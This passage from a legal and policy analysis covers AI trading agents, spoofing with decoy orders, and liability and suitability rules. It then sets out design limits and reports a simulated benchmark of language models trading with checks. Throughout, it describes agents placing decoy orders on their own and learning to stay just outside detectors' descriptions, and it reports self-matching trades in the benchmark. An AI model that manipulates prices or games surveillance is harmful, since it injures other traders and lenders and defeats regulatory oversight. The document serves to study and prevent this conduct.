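Closing some of the remaining gaps would require a new standard of liability. The smallest change would be to extend the futures spoofing ban to cover recklessness. The case for this is that developers and clients often get warnings, and the law can require them to respond without proof that they wanted decoy orders.

Congress couldn't just add "reckless" to the statute, because an order is a spoof order only if it is placed with intent to cancel. A workable offense would have to describe the orders without referring to intent, for example as large orders that an agent repeatedly withdraws when its orders on the other side fill. A person would commit the offense by running an agent despite an obvious risk that it would trade this way.

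A recklessness standard would still not cover a client with a new agent and no warnings, which seems fair, or a developer that never tested for decoy orders. But a court might treat failure to test as reckless once the danger is well known. Liability would then depend on what the industry knew at the time, and a developer in 2026 could point out that no case from a real market had been published.

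In a 2024 speech, *Regulating AI in Financial Markets*, then CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson urged heavier fines for people who intentionally use AI for fraud or manipulation. This proposal still depends on intent, so it might deter a trader like Coscia but adds nothing when the agent chose the decoy by itself.

### Negligence and the cost of a check

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) make the broadest case for objective standards in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions of their own, but that people use and benefit from them. They conclude that the law should either attribute intentions to the software or judge its behavior by an objective standard of care. They also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a program.

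Their main examples are defamation and copyright, and the first option does not transfer easily to trading. If courts presumed that software intends the foreseeable results of its actions, ordinary large purchases would count as manipulation. The second option is more promising because courts would compare what happened with what a careful developer, broker or client would have done.

One way to decide this comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Someone is careless who does not take a precaution when

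cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer's agents, used by 200,000 clients, place a total of 20 decoy orders a day, and each costs other traders $400. Over 250 trading days, those traders would lose $2 million. A check that stopped 90% of the decoys would prevent $1.8 million of that loss, so a developer that refused to spend $500,000 a year on the check would be negligent.

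The result depends heavily on the size of the trades. A decoy that saved 0.2% on $8,000, the average Robinhood agent customer's total trading, would cost other traders only $16. The check would then prevent $72,000 of harm a year, and the same developer would be acting reasonably. These figures probably understate the harm, since traders who stop trusting displayed orders will offer everybody worse prices, but a court would find that effect very hard to measure.

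In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yesha Yadav (2016) objected to negligence on other grounds. She argued that algorithms react to one another in ways that even careful programmers cannot foresee, which leaves courts without a clear standard of care. This is less of a problem for decoys than for sudden crashes. A developer may not be able to predict a flash crash, but it can simulate an afternoon of buying and count the large offers that the agent withdraws. Notice 15-09 and Regulation 2017/589 also give courts a starting point for defining the standard of care.

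Private lawsuits would be a weak way to enforce the standard. The people who sold to the agent do not know who traded with them, most lost only a few dollars, and courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A regulator would have to bring most cases.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would make the developer or client liable for each decoy order, however careful they had been. The developer, rather than a court, would decide whether a $500,000 safeguard was worth buying, knowing it would be liable for the decoy orders it failed to prevent. If no safeguard worked well enough, it would also have a reason to release fewer agents or keep them out of thinly traded stocks. A negligence rule gives it little reason to do either once it has taken reasonable care.

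This reasoning assumes that the developer pays for every decoy. If regulators detect only one in ten, a fine equal to the $400 harm makes the developer pay a tenth of the harm on average. To cover all of it, the fine would need to be $4,000 per detected decoy. A fine ten times the harm is easy to justify against a deliberate spoofer, but it looks harsh against a company that did everything it could.

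Yadav had similar worries about algorithmic trading in general. Some errors are unavoidable, and punishing all of them could drive away firms whose trading helps other investors. The losses from a serious failure might also exceed what the responsible firm can pay, and when several algorithms react to each other, it may be impossible to say which one caused the loss.

Strict liability is also hard to apply to market manipulation for a more basic reason. It removes the need to prove fault, but a court must still establish what the developer is liable for. The damage is visible when a truck hits a wall, but when an agent cancels an offer, the court has to decide whether the offer was a decoy. To do that, it needs either the agent's reasons or a test based on the orders themselves.

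### Judging the effect on the market

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal, regardless of intent. A similar US test could cover trading agents without changing the legal definition of a person or of intent. Its supporters can point out that a seller misled into accepting $9.98 instead of $10.00 loses the same two cents whether a person, a program or no one planned it.

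An honest offer can move the price as much as a deceptive one. If the client had really wanted to sell 10,000 shares at $10.03, the market might also have fallen two cents, and sellers would have lost the same amount. A test based only on price would cover both offers, while a test based on whether the signal was misleading requires establishing whether the offer was genuine, which brings back some of the inquiry into purpose that the test was supposed to avoid.

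In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl doubt that current law can cope, arguing that opaque trading algorithms can undermine rules that depend on causation as well as those that depend on intent. European regulators still have to connect an order with a misleading signal and with a person responsible for it. When several learning algorithms react to each other within seconds, both connections may be unclear.

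A test based on conduct would be easier to apply. FINRA already describes layering by conduct, and regulators could extend this approach to single large offers or to patterns across accounts that use the same model. Traders would know in advance what to avoid, but dishonest ones could use that knowledge to evade the test, and an agent might learn to stay just outside the description, as Byrd's penalized programs may have done. Regulators would have to update the description regularly and keep a broader ban on deception to cover what it misses.

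### The case for leaving the rules alone

Many officials think existing rules are adequate because they govern what firms do, not the tools they use, and have already survived the move from trading floors to computers. These officials argue that rules about particular AI models would soon be out of date and might favor whichever technology the regulator had in mind. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has taken this view, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. He said the SEC would not tell firms which models to use, but that firms should expect it to examine how they govern and explain their models.

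The argument works well for brokers, because Rule 15c3-5 already applies to a faulty agent as it did to Knight Capital's faulty software. The argument works less well for rules that require intent, because when an agent places a decoy order, there may be nobody with the required intent to charge.

The blog elmerdata.ai makes a similar point about Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy. The principle clearly applies when a broker builds the agent and offers it to customers, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the broker supplies an account, another company supplies the model, and the customer connects them. Atkins has mentioned a possible rule on how the definition of a broker applies to trading software. Such a rule could settle part of this question, but it might exempt more developers than it covers.

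### Where the agencies stand

Foster, Sherman and five other House members sent Atkins a letter with 13 questions on June 23, 2026 (Rep. Foster's office, 2026). They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's duties, and when a developer would have to register. They also asked about transaction logs, limits on order size, and whether agents trained on similar data might contribute to manipulation. Their last question was whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

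The members also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025. They requested answers by July 31. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply, and it was not required to send one. Atkins's July 7 statement on the year's regulatory agenda announced no rules on agentic trading, according to elmerdata.ai.

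In September, the CFTC announced a series of public forums and devoted the first, on October 28, to AI and agentic finance (CFTC, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), one of its two sessions examined whether and how the agency's rules apply when agents trade for market participants. The agenda contained topics for discussion but no proposed rules.

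At the forum, CFTC Chairman Michael Selig described a refrigerator that earns rewards on Ether, a cryptocurrency, and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used the example to ask whether the developer must register, who is responsible for the agent's actions, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. He said current rules assume regulators can identify each participant and its role. Agents built on similar models might also trade in the same direction at once, and their speed could make surveillance harder.

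Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the CFTC may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice and is already meeting firms that want to build such tools. Selig has not said whether those rules would change what the CFTC must prove about intent.

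FINRA has gone furthest in describing actual controls. In January 2026 it asked brokers how they were approaching agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026), and on December 7 it published its oversight report for 2027. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). The safeguards FINRA suggests for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading systems. Denying access to trading systems makes sense for an agent that summarizes documents for a broker's staff, but it would rule out customers' trading agents entirely.

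## Suitability and the limits of obeying the client

The agent's decoy offer hurt the people who sold to the agent, but it saved the client $400. A separate body of law protects clients from the firms that serve them, mainly by requiring that trades suit the client and that firms not put their own profits first. A decoy that saves the client money raises few problems under these rules. An agent could follow all of them while manipulating the market, and an agent that trades honestly could still lose its client's savings.

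### What the duties protect

A broker usually knows more about investments than its clients do, and often earns more when they trade. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* therefore imposes three obligations on a broker that recommends a trade or an investment strategy:

- Reasonable basis: the broker must understand the investment well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific: it must suit this client, given facts such as age, other investments, financial needs and tolerance for risk.
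- Quantitative: a series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks sensible alone.

Since 2020, a stricter SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, has replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to people investing for personal or family purposes. *Regulation best interest*, the rule's text in the eCFR, has the same three parts in its duty of care but requires the recommendation to be in the client's best interest. The broker must also identify its conflicts of interest and at least disclose them. It must reduce the effect of conflicts that tempt individual employees to put themselves or the firm ahead of the client, and it may not run sales contests for particular securities.

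Investment advisers, who are paid for the advice itself, owe a fiduciary duty that covers the whole relationship. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) says that an adviser must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". Robo-advisers, which manage portfolios automatically, owe the same duty as human advisers. The SEC can prove some violations by showing that an adviser was negligent, even if the adviser intended nothing wrong.

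### Whose idea the trade was

Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest apply only when a broker makes a recommendation. Neither defines the word, so FINRA decides case by case. Under its older guidance, FINRA considers whether a reasonable person would take a message as a call to trade and how closely the message is tailored to the recipient. Marketing material alone ordinarily doesn't count as a recommendation. A broker can therefore advertise agentic accounts to everyone, but Regulation Best Interest probably applies if the broker urges a particular client to open one, because the rule also covers recommendations of accounts.

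If a client calls and orders 100 shares of a failing airline, the broker can place the order without asking about the client's savings, because the money is the client's and the broker did not encourage the purchase. Reviewing every such order would also make cheap brokerage very difficult. A beginner can still lose just as much on their own bad idea as on a broker's, and American law mostly accepts that risk, with some exceptions. Before a broker lets a client trade options, for example, it must look into the client's finances and approve the account, even if it never recommends a trade.

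This distinction is harder to apply when the client sets a goal and software chooses the trade. If a broker's own agent answers a client's question by naming a fund to buy, it has probably made a recommendation on the broker's behalf, even though the client asked for one. Letting the agent trade without the client's approval would not help the broker avoid the duty, because FINRA and the SEC have long held that brokers who trade for a client without telling them have implicitly recommended those trades.

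According to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, a broker that agrees to monitor an account becomes responsible for implicit recommendations to hold what is in it. If a broker promises that its agent will watch a portfolio around the clock, each check that ends without a trade might be an implicit recommendation to hold.

The broker's position is much easier to defend when the client connects an outside agent. Robinhood tells customers that it does not recommend these agents. A broker cannot disclaim its duties under Rule 2111, but those duties do not apply if it really made no recommendation.

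### How much discretion the agent has

A person has discretion over an account if they can choose trades without asking the client first. FINRA Rule 3260 requires the client's written permission before anyone at a broker uses discretion. The broker must also promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often for excessive trading. An earlier version of the rule, quoted in the Federal Register (2019), required the client to authorize "a stated individual or individuals". That wording fits software badly, because a broker could name an employee as responsible for its agent, but the employee wouldn't be choosing the trades.

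Permission is not necessary when the client specifies the security and quantity and leaves only the price and timing open, although this limited authority normally expires at the end of the day. For example, an agent told to buy 20,000 shares by the close has almost no discretion in legal terms, even though it may place and cancel dozens of orders.

This also means that the client never authorized the agent to offer 10,000 shares for sale. If the broker runs the agent, the offer may be improper for that reason alone, without proof of an intent to cancel it. But this argument depends on what else the client agreed to. Robinhood's terms for outside agents authorize them to "execute trades on your behalf", which seems broad enough to include a sale.

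Wider discretion can turn a broker into an investment adviser. A broker may give advice without following the rules for advisers if the advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and the broker receives no special payment for the advice. In the same 2019 document, the SEC concluded that unlimited discretion is never "solely incidental". It allowed several limited kinds of discretion, such as choosing a bond with a given credit rating and maturity, acting for a client who is briefly unavailable, or trading within specific parameters that the client has set.

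### Three instructions

The table applies these definitions to an agent that a broker or a registered adviser runs.

| Instruction | Is there advice? | Is there discretion? | Must the firm know the client's finances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100 shares of a named stock | No | At most over price and timing | No |
| Build a portfolio for retirement | Yes | Yes, unless the client approves each trade | Yes |
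| Make as much as possible this month | Yes | Yes, with almost no limits | Yes |

The answers about the named stock assume that the client chose it. If the agent had suggested the company ten minutes earlier, the order would follow from a recommendation, and the broker would need a reasonable basis to believe that the purchase was in the client's best interest.

Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Robinhood promoted building a portfolio as one use of agentic trading when it launched the feature. A 30-year-old client can probably wait for a fall in share prices to reverse, while one who retires next year may have to sell while prices are low. The agent therefore has to find out the client's age, savings and need for cash. FINRA lets brokers rely on a client's answers unless something suggests they are wrong, but doesn't let them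 make up answers to questions the client declined to answer. A language model that assumed a client was 40 when the client had declined to give an age would break that rule.

Whether the client must approve each trade may determine which body of law applies. If the client reviews each trade, the broker's agent is making recommendations under Regulation Best Interest. If the client turns approvals off and lets the agent manage the portfolio, the agent has the kind of continuing discretion that the SEC associates with investment advisers. Changing this setting could therefore have much greater legal consequences for the firm than for the customer.

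The instruction "make as much as possible this month" gives the agent the client's goal and time horizon, but not whether the client can afford to lose. FINRA's guidance describes risk tolerance as both the ability and the willingness to accept losses, and this instruction shows willingness at most. A client may reasonably gamble with a small part of their wealth in a separate account, and FINRA allows different investment profiles for different accounts if the firm has evidence that the client wants them. But the firm should hesitate if the client gives the same instruction for money they need for next month's rent.

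It also encourages rapid trading. Suppose the account holds $10,000 and the agent buys and sells that amount once on each of 21 trading days:

turnover in the month = $210,000 of purchases / $10,000 = 21

That is an annual rate of about 252, and regulators have often treated a rate above 6 as a sign of excessive trading. If each round trip costs 0.1% in bid-ask spread, the account must earn $210 in the month to break even. Whether trading is excessive doesn't depend on any single number, and a client who knowingly asked for a month of fast trading has a weaker complaint than one whose broker suggested it. But the client may not have realized that the agent would trade the whole balance every day.

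If the client connects an outside agent instead, the trades are the same, but perhaps nobody has to ask these questions. The broker has made no recommendation. The agent may know a lot about the client, because it can read the client's other Robinhood accounts, but that knowledge creates a duty only if the agent's developer counts as an adviser.

### Whether the developer is an adviser

American law defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about buying or selling securities. The definition excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

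The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe sold investment newsletters after the SEC had barred him from working with an investment adviser. The Court ruled that he could continue because the newsletters went to the general public, were not tailored to any subscriber's portfolio or needs, and were not timed to particular market events. In a footnote, the Court observed that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled subscribers' money, made decisions for their accounts, or dealt with them individually about their investments.

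An autonomous trading agent reads one client's holdings, responds to that client's instructions and trades with that client's money, often because the market has just moved. The publisher's exclusion is therefore a weak defense for the agent's developer, though it would probably protect a company whose model wrote the same daily market commentary for everyone.

Developers have a better argument that they sell software and are not in the business of giving investment advice. As with registration as a broker, this is more convincing for the maker of a general assistant than for a company that markets an agent for investing and writes the agent's standing instructions. The SEC's treatment of robo-advisers shows that automation alone does not exempt a firm from regulation as an adviser, but the robo-adviser firms decided how to allocate their clients' money. A developer whose model generates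 a different portfolio for each client may never have made such a decision.

The statute's definition of investment discretion could help the SEC here. It includes a person who decides what an account will buy or sell "even though some other person may have responsibility" for the decision. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's position is that an agent's investment decisions are the user's, but under this definition that does not settle who had discretion. The SEC would still need to identify a person who made the decisions, and the developer would reply that the software made them.

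A developer might also claim that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. The Court avoided the First Amendment question in *Lowe*. Three justices thought Lowe was an investment adviser, but agreed that the government could not stop him from publishing altogether. A free speech argument would be harder to make for software that places orders.

If developers are advisers, they have to understand each retail client's finances, seek good prices and disclose conflicts. They can agree with a client to do a narrower job, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary duty. The SEC told advisers to examine thinly traded stocks with particular care before recommending them to retail clients. These protections would help clients with small accounts, which is why the House letter from Rep. Foster's office asked when developers must register. But they would do little for the people who sold to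 the agent at $9.98, because those sellers are not the developer's clients.

### Conflicts in the software

Regulation Best Interest has a gap that matters more when software makes the recommendations. Suppose a broker earns money whenever its clients trade, and engineers adjust its agent until the average client trades 30 times a month instead of 20. The rule requires the broker to reduce conflicts that influence "a natural person", such as a bonus for a salesperson, but no salesperson is involved here. The broker must still disclose the conflict and may not put its own interests ahead of the client's, but a regulator would have to show from the agent's behavior that the broker had put its own interests first.

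The SEC tried to address conflicts like this in July 2023 with *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), which would have applied to brokers and advisers that used predictive technology to interact with investors. According to the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, firms would have had to look for conflicts that placed their interests ahead of investors' interests, then "eliminate or neutralize" the effects. They would also have had to keep records of how they complied. For the broker in the example, disclosing that the agent encouraged more trading would not have been enough.

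Critics thought the proposal was far too broad. The law firm Dechert objected in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* that it treated ordinary ways of earning money as conflicts. A broker paid per trade wants more trades, and an adviser paid a percentage of a client's assets wants the client to bring in more money. The usual remedy is to disclose such conflicts to clients and let them decide. The objection has some force for fees that clients can easily see, but disclosure works less well when the conflict is in a model's training and the client cannot tell which trades it caused.

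In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, and said any future action would need a new proposal. The withdrawn rule probably would have covered an agent inside a broker's app, but not one from an unregulated developer. It wouldn't have dealt with the decoy offer in either case, because the firm gained nothing at the client's expense.

Advisers do not have detailed replacement guidance. In October 2026 the head of the SEC's investment management division told them not to wait for it, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). For now, advisers must apply principles from 2019 to software that can choose and place its own trades.

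### European rules

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, requires a firm to assess suitability when it gives personal advice or manages a portfolio at its own discretion. For most other services, the firm checks only whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the client doesn't, the firm may go ahead after warning them. The firm can skip this check when a client chooses to buy a simple product such as a listed share.

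The order for 100 named shares would therefore need no assessment in the EU, while the retirement portfolio and the month of trading would need a full one if an investment firm ran the agent. EU law is stricter than FINRA's rules about missing information. A firm that cannot get the information it needs to assess suitability must not recommend anything, whereas an American broker may still make a recommendation if it knows enough about the client. Regulation 2017/565 also expressly makes a firm just as responsible for suitability when it uses an automated system for advice or trading decisions as when it uses people.

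ESMA applied these rules to AI in its May 2024 statement. It called for careful quality checks on AI tools used for advice or portfolio management, including tests under different market conditions. The statement also covers tools that staff use without their managers' approval. In March 2025, ESMA warned investors about relying on publicly available AI tools, which regulators generally do not authorize or supervise. That warning leaves clients to protect themselves, but a developer that manages European clients' portfolios through an agent may itself need authorization as an investment firm.

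Britain has similar suitability rules. Since April 2026 it has also allowed authorized firms to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest products for groups of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. Targeted support might suit an agent that proposes a standard retirement fund, but not one that trades a client's account as it chooses.

### A client who accepts every risk

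Suppose the client in the example now owns 50,000 shares and has borrowed against them. The lender will value the shares at Friday's closing price. The client tells an outside agent to keep the price at $10.00 or higher until then, and says that losing all the money in the account would be acceptable.

The client's acceptance of the risk largely settles the suitability question. People are allowed to make bad investments with their own money, and nobody recommended this plan, so the broker doesn't have to decide whether it is wise. If a registered adviser ran the agent, a general waiver would not protect the adviser, but the client's informed consent to a specific risk would count for much more.

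None of that makes the plan lawful. Suppose the agent buys 6,000 shares at $10.00 during the week, stops after Friday's close, and the price falls to $9.40. The client loses $3,600 on those shares, a risk it had accepted. Another investor who bought 1,000 shares at $10.00 on Thursday, believing ordinary demand supported the price, loses $600. The lender overvalued its collateral by $30,000. Neither the investor nor the lender accepted any risk of manipulation, and the client had no right to accept it for them.

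The client's willingness to lose money is also evidence of manipulation. Someone who wants a price held up "whatever it costs" is not looking for a good investment, so the purchases would probably fail the *Phillips* test.

A different client might think the company is worth $11.00 a share and ask the agent to buy up to 6,000 more at $10.00. That is lawful even if the orders are identical, because this client wants the shares. Suitability is the more serious concern here. If the agent suggested the purchase, its operator should have considered whether someone with 50,000 shares of one thinly traded company ought to own more.

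An adviser's duty to adopt the client's goals does not oblige it to prop up a price. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires a human agent to follow a client's instructions only if they are lawful, so refusing is not disloyal. For a risky but lawful trade, a trading agent can use a confirmation screen to explain the possible loss, ask whether the client wants to continue, and then do as it is told. If it asked the client to confirm the plan to hold the price at $10.00, a "yes" would only help prosecutors prove intent.

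## Constraints on what an agent may do

An agent that refuses a client's instruction to prop up a price until Friday could still offer 10,000 shares at $10.03 to lower the price of its own purchases. If nobody asked for that offer, the agent has no instruction to refuse. A developer therefore needs constraints at four points.

| Control point | Requirement | Main rules it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Accept lawful requests, ask about unclear ones and refuse the rest | Exchange Act sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b), under which the client's purpose matters |
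| Objective | Give no credit for savings that come from misleading displays | Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute, as applied to a developer that knows about decoys |
| Single order | Place an order only if the client would welcome a fill, and never trade against the client's own orders | The futures spoofing ban, and section 9(a)(1) on wash trades |
| Order pattern | Limit displays, cancellations and trading near the close | FINRA's description of layering, the futures closing-period rule, and Article 12 in the EU |

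American law does not require an unregulated developer to build any of this, although ignoring decoys seen in testing would weaken its legal position.

### The instruction

Most instructions need no discussion. The difficult ones are those that would be lawful from one client and manipulative from another.

| The client's instruction | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy 20,000 shares by the close, as cheaply as possible" | Accept, and warn that late purchases may be expensive | The client wants the shares |
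| "Don't let anyone notice there's a big buyer" | Accept | Small orders hide the full size without giving false information |
| "Sell 10,000 at $10.03 if anyone will pay it, and buy 20,000 at $10.00" | Accept, but keep the offer open to real buyers | The client would welcome both trades |
| "Buy 6,000 shares in the last five minutes on Friday" | Ask why the timing matters | This is marking the close if the client wants to raise the closing price |
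| "Sell 500 shares from one account and buy them in my other one" | Ask, and suggest a transfer between the accounts | The trade would add to reported volume without changing the owner |
| "Put in a big futures bid to see how people react, then cancel it" | Refuse | The client intends to cancel before placing the bid |
| "Keep the price at $10.00 or higher until Friday" | Refuse | The client wants the price, not the shares |
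| "Make the stock look busy" | Refuse | The purpose is to give a false appearance of trading |

The agent should ask its question neutrally. "Why does it have to be the last five minutes?" may produce an honest answer, while "You aren't trying to affect the closing price, are you?" prompts the client to say no. Some clients will lie anyway, but a false answer makes it harder for them to blame the agent later.

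The agent also needs to remember what it has refused. Suppose the client who wanted the price held at $10.00 comes back an hour later and asks for a standing bid for 6,000 shares at $10.00. That would ordinarily be an acceptable request, but after the earlier conversation it looks like the same plan, and the agent should refuse unless the client can explain what has changed. If the client switches to another company's agent, the new agent will have no record of the earlier refusal.

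Some evidence suggests that current models refuse blatant requests. *TradeGauntlet* asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to devise spoofing that would escape surveillance, and the model declined in all 240 rounds. But this test covered only one model and one bluntly worded prompt. A real client is more likely to describe the result they want than to spell out the method.

Screening instructions can't stop a client who hides the purpose, or an agent that comes up with a decoy by itself.

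### The objective

Developers commonly score a buying agent by comparing the price it paid with the market price when it started. This score counts the $400 saved by the decoy order at $10.03 in the agent's favor, even if the developer uses the score only to choose between models.

In a simulator, the developer can run the same afternoon twice, once with prices that respond to the agent's displayed orders and once with prices that don't:

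gain from display = result when prices respond − result when they do not

*TradeGauntlet* calculates this difference for each of its simulated traders. If an agent saves $700 in the first run and $300 in the second, the display accounted for $400 of the savings, and the developer should credit the agent with only $300.

Honest traders also gain from displaying their orders. In the same simulations, a patient market-maker quoting in the ordinary way also did better when prices responded. If the developer removed every such gain from the score, an agent would have less reason to post honest quotes.

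For an agent that only buys, a narrower correction would work better. The developer could let simulated prices respond to the agent's bids but not to its offers. The agent would still learn that a large bid raises the price, which every buyer needs to know, but it could not learn that a large offer lowers it.

Kurshan and colleagues describe another approach, in which one network placed orders and a second was used to detect spoofing. Eventually the first could avoid detection only by making markets honestly. This result is encouraging, but the method discourages only the spoofing that the second network can recognize. Byrd's recognizer had the same weakness.

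Changing the score matters less for a language model that has not been trained on trading costs. Its objective comes mostly from its instructions, which the developer can change from "as cheaply as possible" to "as cheaply as possible, using only orders the client would be glad to have filled". That wording rules out decoy orders, but the model may not follow it, so the developer also needs checks that run outside the model.

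### The single order

Before placing an order, the agent can ask whether filling the whole order immediately would bring the client closer to their goal. If the client needs to buy 20,000 shares, a bid for 1,000 passes this test, but an offer to sell 10,000 fails because the client would then have to buy 30,000.

Software outside the model can enforce a cruder version by rejecting every sell order when the client has asked only to buy. This would have stopped the decoy, and it would also stop the agent from selling 3,000 real shares just before four o'clock to lower the price in the closing auction. The agent would lose little, only the chance to sell at $10.03 and buy back at $10.00, which the client never mentioned.

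The rule is harder to apply to an agent that manages a portfolio and has good reasons to buy and sell on the same day. The developer could require such an agent to choose a target holding first, then reject orders that would move the account away from it. The agent could still choose a dishonest target, but reversing the direction of its trades for ten minutes would leave an obvious trace.

An agent that bids for 40 futures contracts when its client needs 20 is probably trading in good faith, but it would have to explain why it cancelled the extra bids. A simple limit would cap its unfilled bids at the number of contracts the client still needs. The agent would then fill the order more slowly, which is a drawback in a fast market.

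CME's Rule 575, which requires traders to enter orders with the intent to trade, also covers the pre-opening period, according to National Law Review's *New CME Rule 575*. Orders entered then can affect the expected opening price before anyone can accept them.

Preventing self-matches is easier because it doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. The software keeps a list of the client's unfilled orders and rejects a new order that would trade against one of them. The list should include orders from the client's other accounts if the software has access to them. Another exact rule applies to futures, where the statute quoted in Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015) bans conduct that "violates bids or offers". Buying at a higher price while a lower offer is available would break this rule, whatever the buyer's reasons.

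These checks have little effect on manipulation through real trades. Neil Phillips wanted all his currency trades to go through, and a client who wants to raise Friday's closing price will also want every order filled.

### The order pattern

Some problems are visible only across several orders. A limit on displayed size should therefore cover all of the account's resting orders on one side of the book and depend on how much other traders are displaying.

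*TradeGauntlet* limited an agent's orders on each side of the market to twice the "reference depth", the median of the number of shares other traders were showing at the best bid and the best offer. In the example at noon, others were showing 900 and 800 shares, so the reference depth is 850 and the limit is 1,700. The 10,000-share offer is almost six times the limit. The agent can still buy its 20,000 shares, but it needs at least twelve successive bids of up to 1,700 each.

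A limit on cancellations needs more care, because a simple cap on the share of orders cancelled would soon stop an agent that is innocently following the price. A better limit would count only large orders that the agent withdraws soon after buying on the other side, which is close to the behavior for which Coscia and the JPMorgan traders were convicted. A separate limit on messages per minute would prevent quote stuffing, which National Law Review's *CME Group Adopts New Disruptive Trading Practices Rule* describes as placing or cancelling orders to overload the quotation system or delay other people's trades. The software should always let the agent cancel, even after it reaches a limit, because otherwise unwanted orders would stay in the market.

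These limits also protect honest clients. Under CME's guidance, the exchange can find intent without a confession if the conduct "more likely than not was intended" to cause a forbidden disruption and had no justification. A client is less likely to have to explain its agent's conduct if the agent never displays more than 1,700 shares.

The developer could cap the agent's share of trading near the close. If the cap is 10% and 10,000 shares trade in the last ten minutes, the agent that still needs 20,000 shares at 3:50 could buy only 1,000. This would prevent most of the jump to $10.30, but the client would miss a deadline that may have been genuine. The agent should warn the client about the cap at noon and let a client with a good reason raise it. For futures, the cap should probably start before the final minutes, because Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions*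 (2013) notes that conduct outside the closing period can also violate the closing-period rule.

A limit on one account cannot detect a pattern spread across many accounts. Kurshan and colleagues suggest adding a second, firm-level layer of controls that would combine orders from all the firm's agents. A broker could run this layer alongside its pre-trade checks under Rule 15c3-5. But if clients of three brokers use the same model, none of the brokers will see the whole pattern.

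### Language models behind the checks

*TradeGauntlet*, from November 2026, tested how language models trade with and without such checks. It ran 1,680 twelve-minute sessions on a simulated order book, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its unfilled orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejections, then chose its next orders.

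In half the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply (a lot is the simulator's unit of quantity). In the other half, it acted as a market-maker, quoting prices to buy and to sell. Some prompts contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The strictest checks limited the size of each order and the total on each side, allowed no more than two prices per side, and rejected orders that would trade against the model's own. They could also block new orders from a model that had cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders.

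Neither model set off any alerts on the buying task, even without checks. As market-makers, they set off alerts only by trading with themselves. The table shows the market-making sessions with no checks and with the strictest checks.

| Model | Reminder | Checks | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
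| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | No | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The self-matches happened when a model placed a new order that crossed one of its own earlier quotes. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to create false volume, and section 9(a)(1) requires that purpose. A broker would still want to prevent self-matches, because they occurred in a third of Sonnet's sessions with neither checks nor a reminder.

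The checks removed every self-match but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%, averaged over both prompts. Most of that reduction probably came from a rule against quoting at a third price on one side, which is unrelated to self-matches and which honest market-makers do all the time. That rule accounted for 63 of the 89 rejected orders. Only 16 would have matched Sonnet's own orders, and 9 broke the limit on total size. A developer that wanted only to prevent self-matches could have dropped the other rules and kept most of the trading.

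With the reminder, Sonnet matched its own orders less often and had no detectable loss of fills. Haiku, which rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, lost about a fifth of its fills with no measurable benefit. A developer therefore can't assume that a reminder that helps one model will help another, or even be harmless.

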